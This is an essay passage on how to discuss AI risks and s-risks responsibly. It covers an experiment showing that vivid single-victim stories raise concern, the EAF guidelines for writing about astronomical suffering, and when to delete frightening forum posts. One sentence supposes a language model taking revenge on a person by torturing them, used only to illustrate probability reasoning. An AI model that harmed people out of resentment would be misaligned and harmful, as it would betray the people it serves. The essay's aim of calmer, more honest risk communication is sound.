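*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment with 1,794 people in the US, the UK and Australia. Each read one story about a risk from AI and rated their concern before and after. Some stories followed a single victim, while others gave statistics on the size of the problem. All the stories increased concern, but those about a single victim increased it more.

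Participants also rated the single-victim stories as more vivid, which seems to explain the difference. After allowing for vividness and for how controllable the risk seemed, the researchers found no significant effect of victim type (b = −0.02, p = 0.422). One figure caption in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes the single-victim stories as less vivid, but this is probably a mistake, because it contradicts the text and the rest of the analysis.

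The experiment shows that concern can be greater for one victim than for a large number, so concern is a poor guide to the size of a risk. Because the experiment measured concern, it doesn't show that vivid stories make people think a harm is more likely. The title's advice is for people who want to raise concern, and someone who wants a sober estimate has reason to do the opposite and start with the least vivid description available.

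A detailed story can be easier to picture than the plain event it illustrates, but it can't be more probable. Whenever "a language model that suffered as a chatbot will take revenge by torturing me" is true, "an AI will torture me" is true as well. It therefore helps to estimate the probability of the plain event first.

People can also underestimate the risk. The frightened poster suspected that many people play it down or ignore it because torture is so unpleasant to think about. That may well be true of some people, and it is a reason to write down estimates even when the subject seems absurd.

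### Guidance from s-risk researchers

Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019), in *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes*, advise people who write publicly about s-risks. Their main concern was that a reader convinced that the future would be terrible might turn to violence, which they reject without qualification. Much of their advice also suits anxious readers, though they weren't writing mainly for them.

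They recommend using graphic descriptions of suffering only where the main point needs them, and adding context, because such descriptions can lead to rash decisions and distort people's sense of how likely an outcome is. They would rather people write about practical ways to reduce s-risks than about how bad the future could be. For uploads, this could mean writing about encrypted brain files, laws against abusing them, and storage contracts that let customers refuse certain kinds of revival. They also ask writers to imagine their least sophisticated reader and check whether that person would come away more pessimistic than the writer is.

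Vollmer and colleagues say that most researchers who work on reducing suffering expect the long-term future to be very positive, and work on s-risks because of their ethical views or because few other people do. A frightened person reading only about the worst outcomes could easily miss this. Vollmer and colleagues also want writers to choose honesty where it conflicts with cooperation, which rules out inventing a comforting number.

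One critic thought that people focused on suffering had to soften their case more than others did in return. A defender replied that balanced arguments would be more convincing anyway. The Effective Altruism Foundation, the organisation behind the guidelines, had at first sent them mainly to the most active authors. In its review of 2019, it admitted that it should have asked for feedback more systematically and published the full text sooner.

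### What to leave in public

People hear about deletions mainly when they fail, so the Roko episode does not prove that deleting a post only spreads it, though it is often taken as proof. In a discussion of the episode, one commenter pointed out that a Reddit bot had removed every post about Tesla from a technology forum for over a year before anybody noticed. A moderator who quietly removes a detailed threat soon after it appears may well keep it from spreading.

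Once many people have read a post, though, deleting it can leave the frightening idea in circulation without the replies that answer it. That is a strong reason to keep the discussion open, even for people who think the idea is worthless. Readers also need to be able to question estimates of a risk that governments and storage companies might do something about.

The case for restraint is strongest for material that adds fear without adding evidence about how likely torture is, such as a new method of torture or a threat addressed to "you, the reader". Writers can put the objections next to the threat and describe the suffering briefly. They can also choose a plain title, since people may see a title without choosing to read the post. One forum user who opposed self-censorship said they had started using the forum less because titles announcing everyone's death were so hard to bear.
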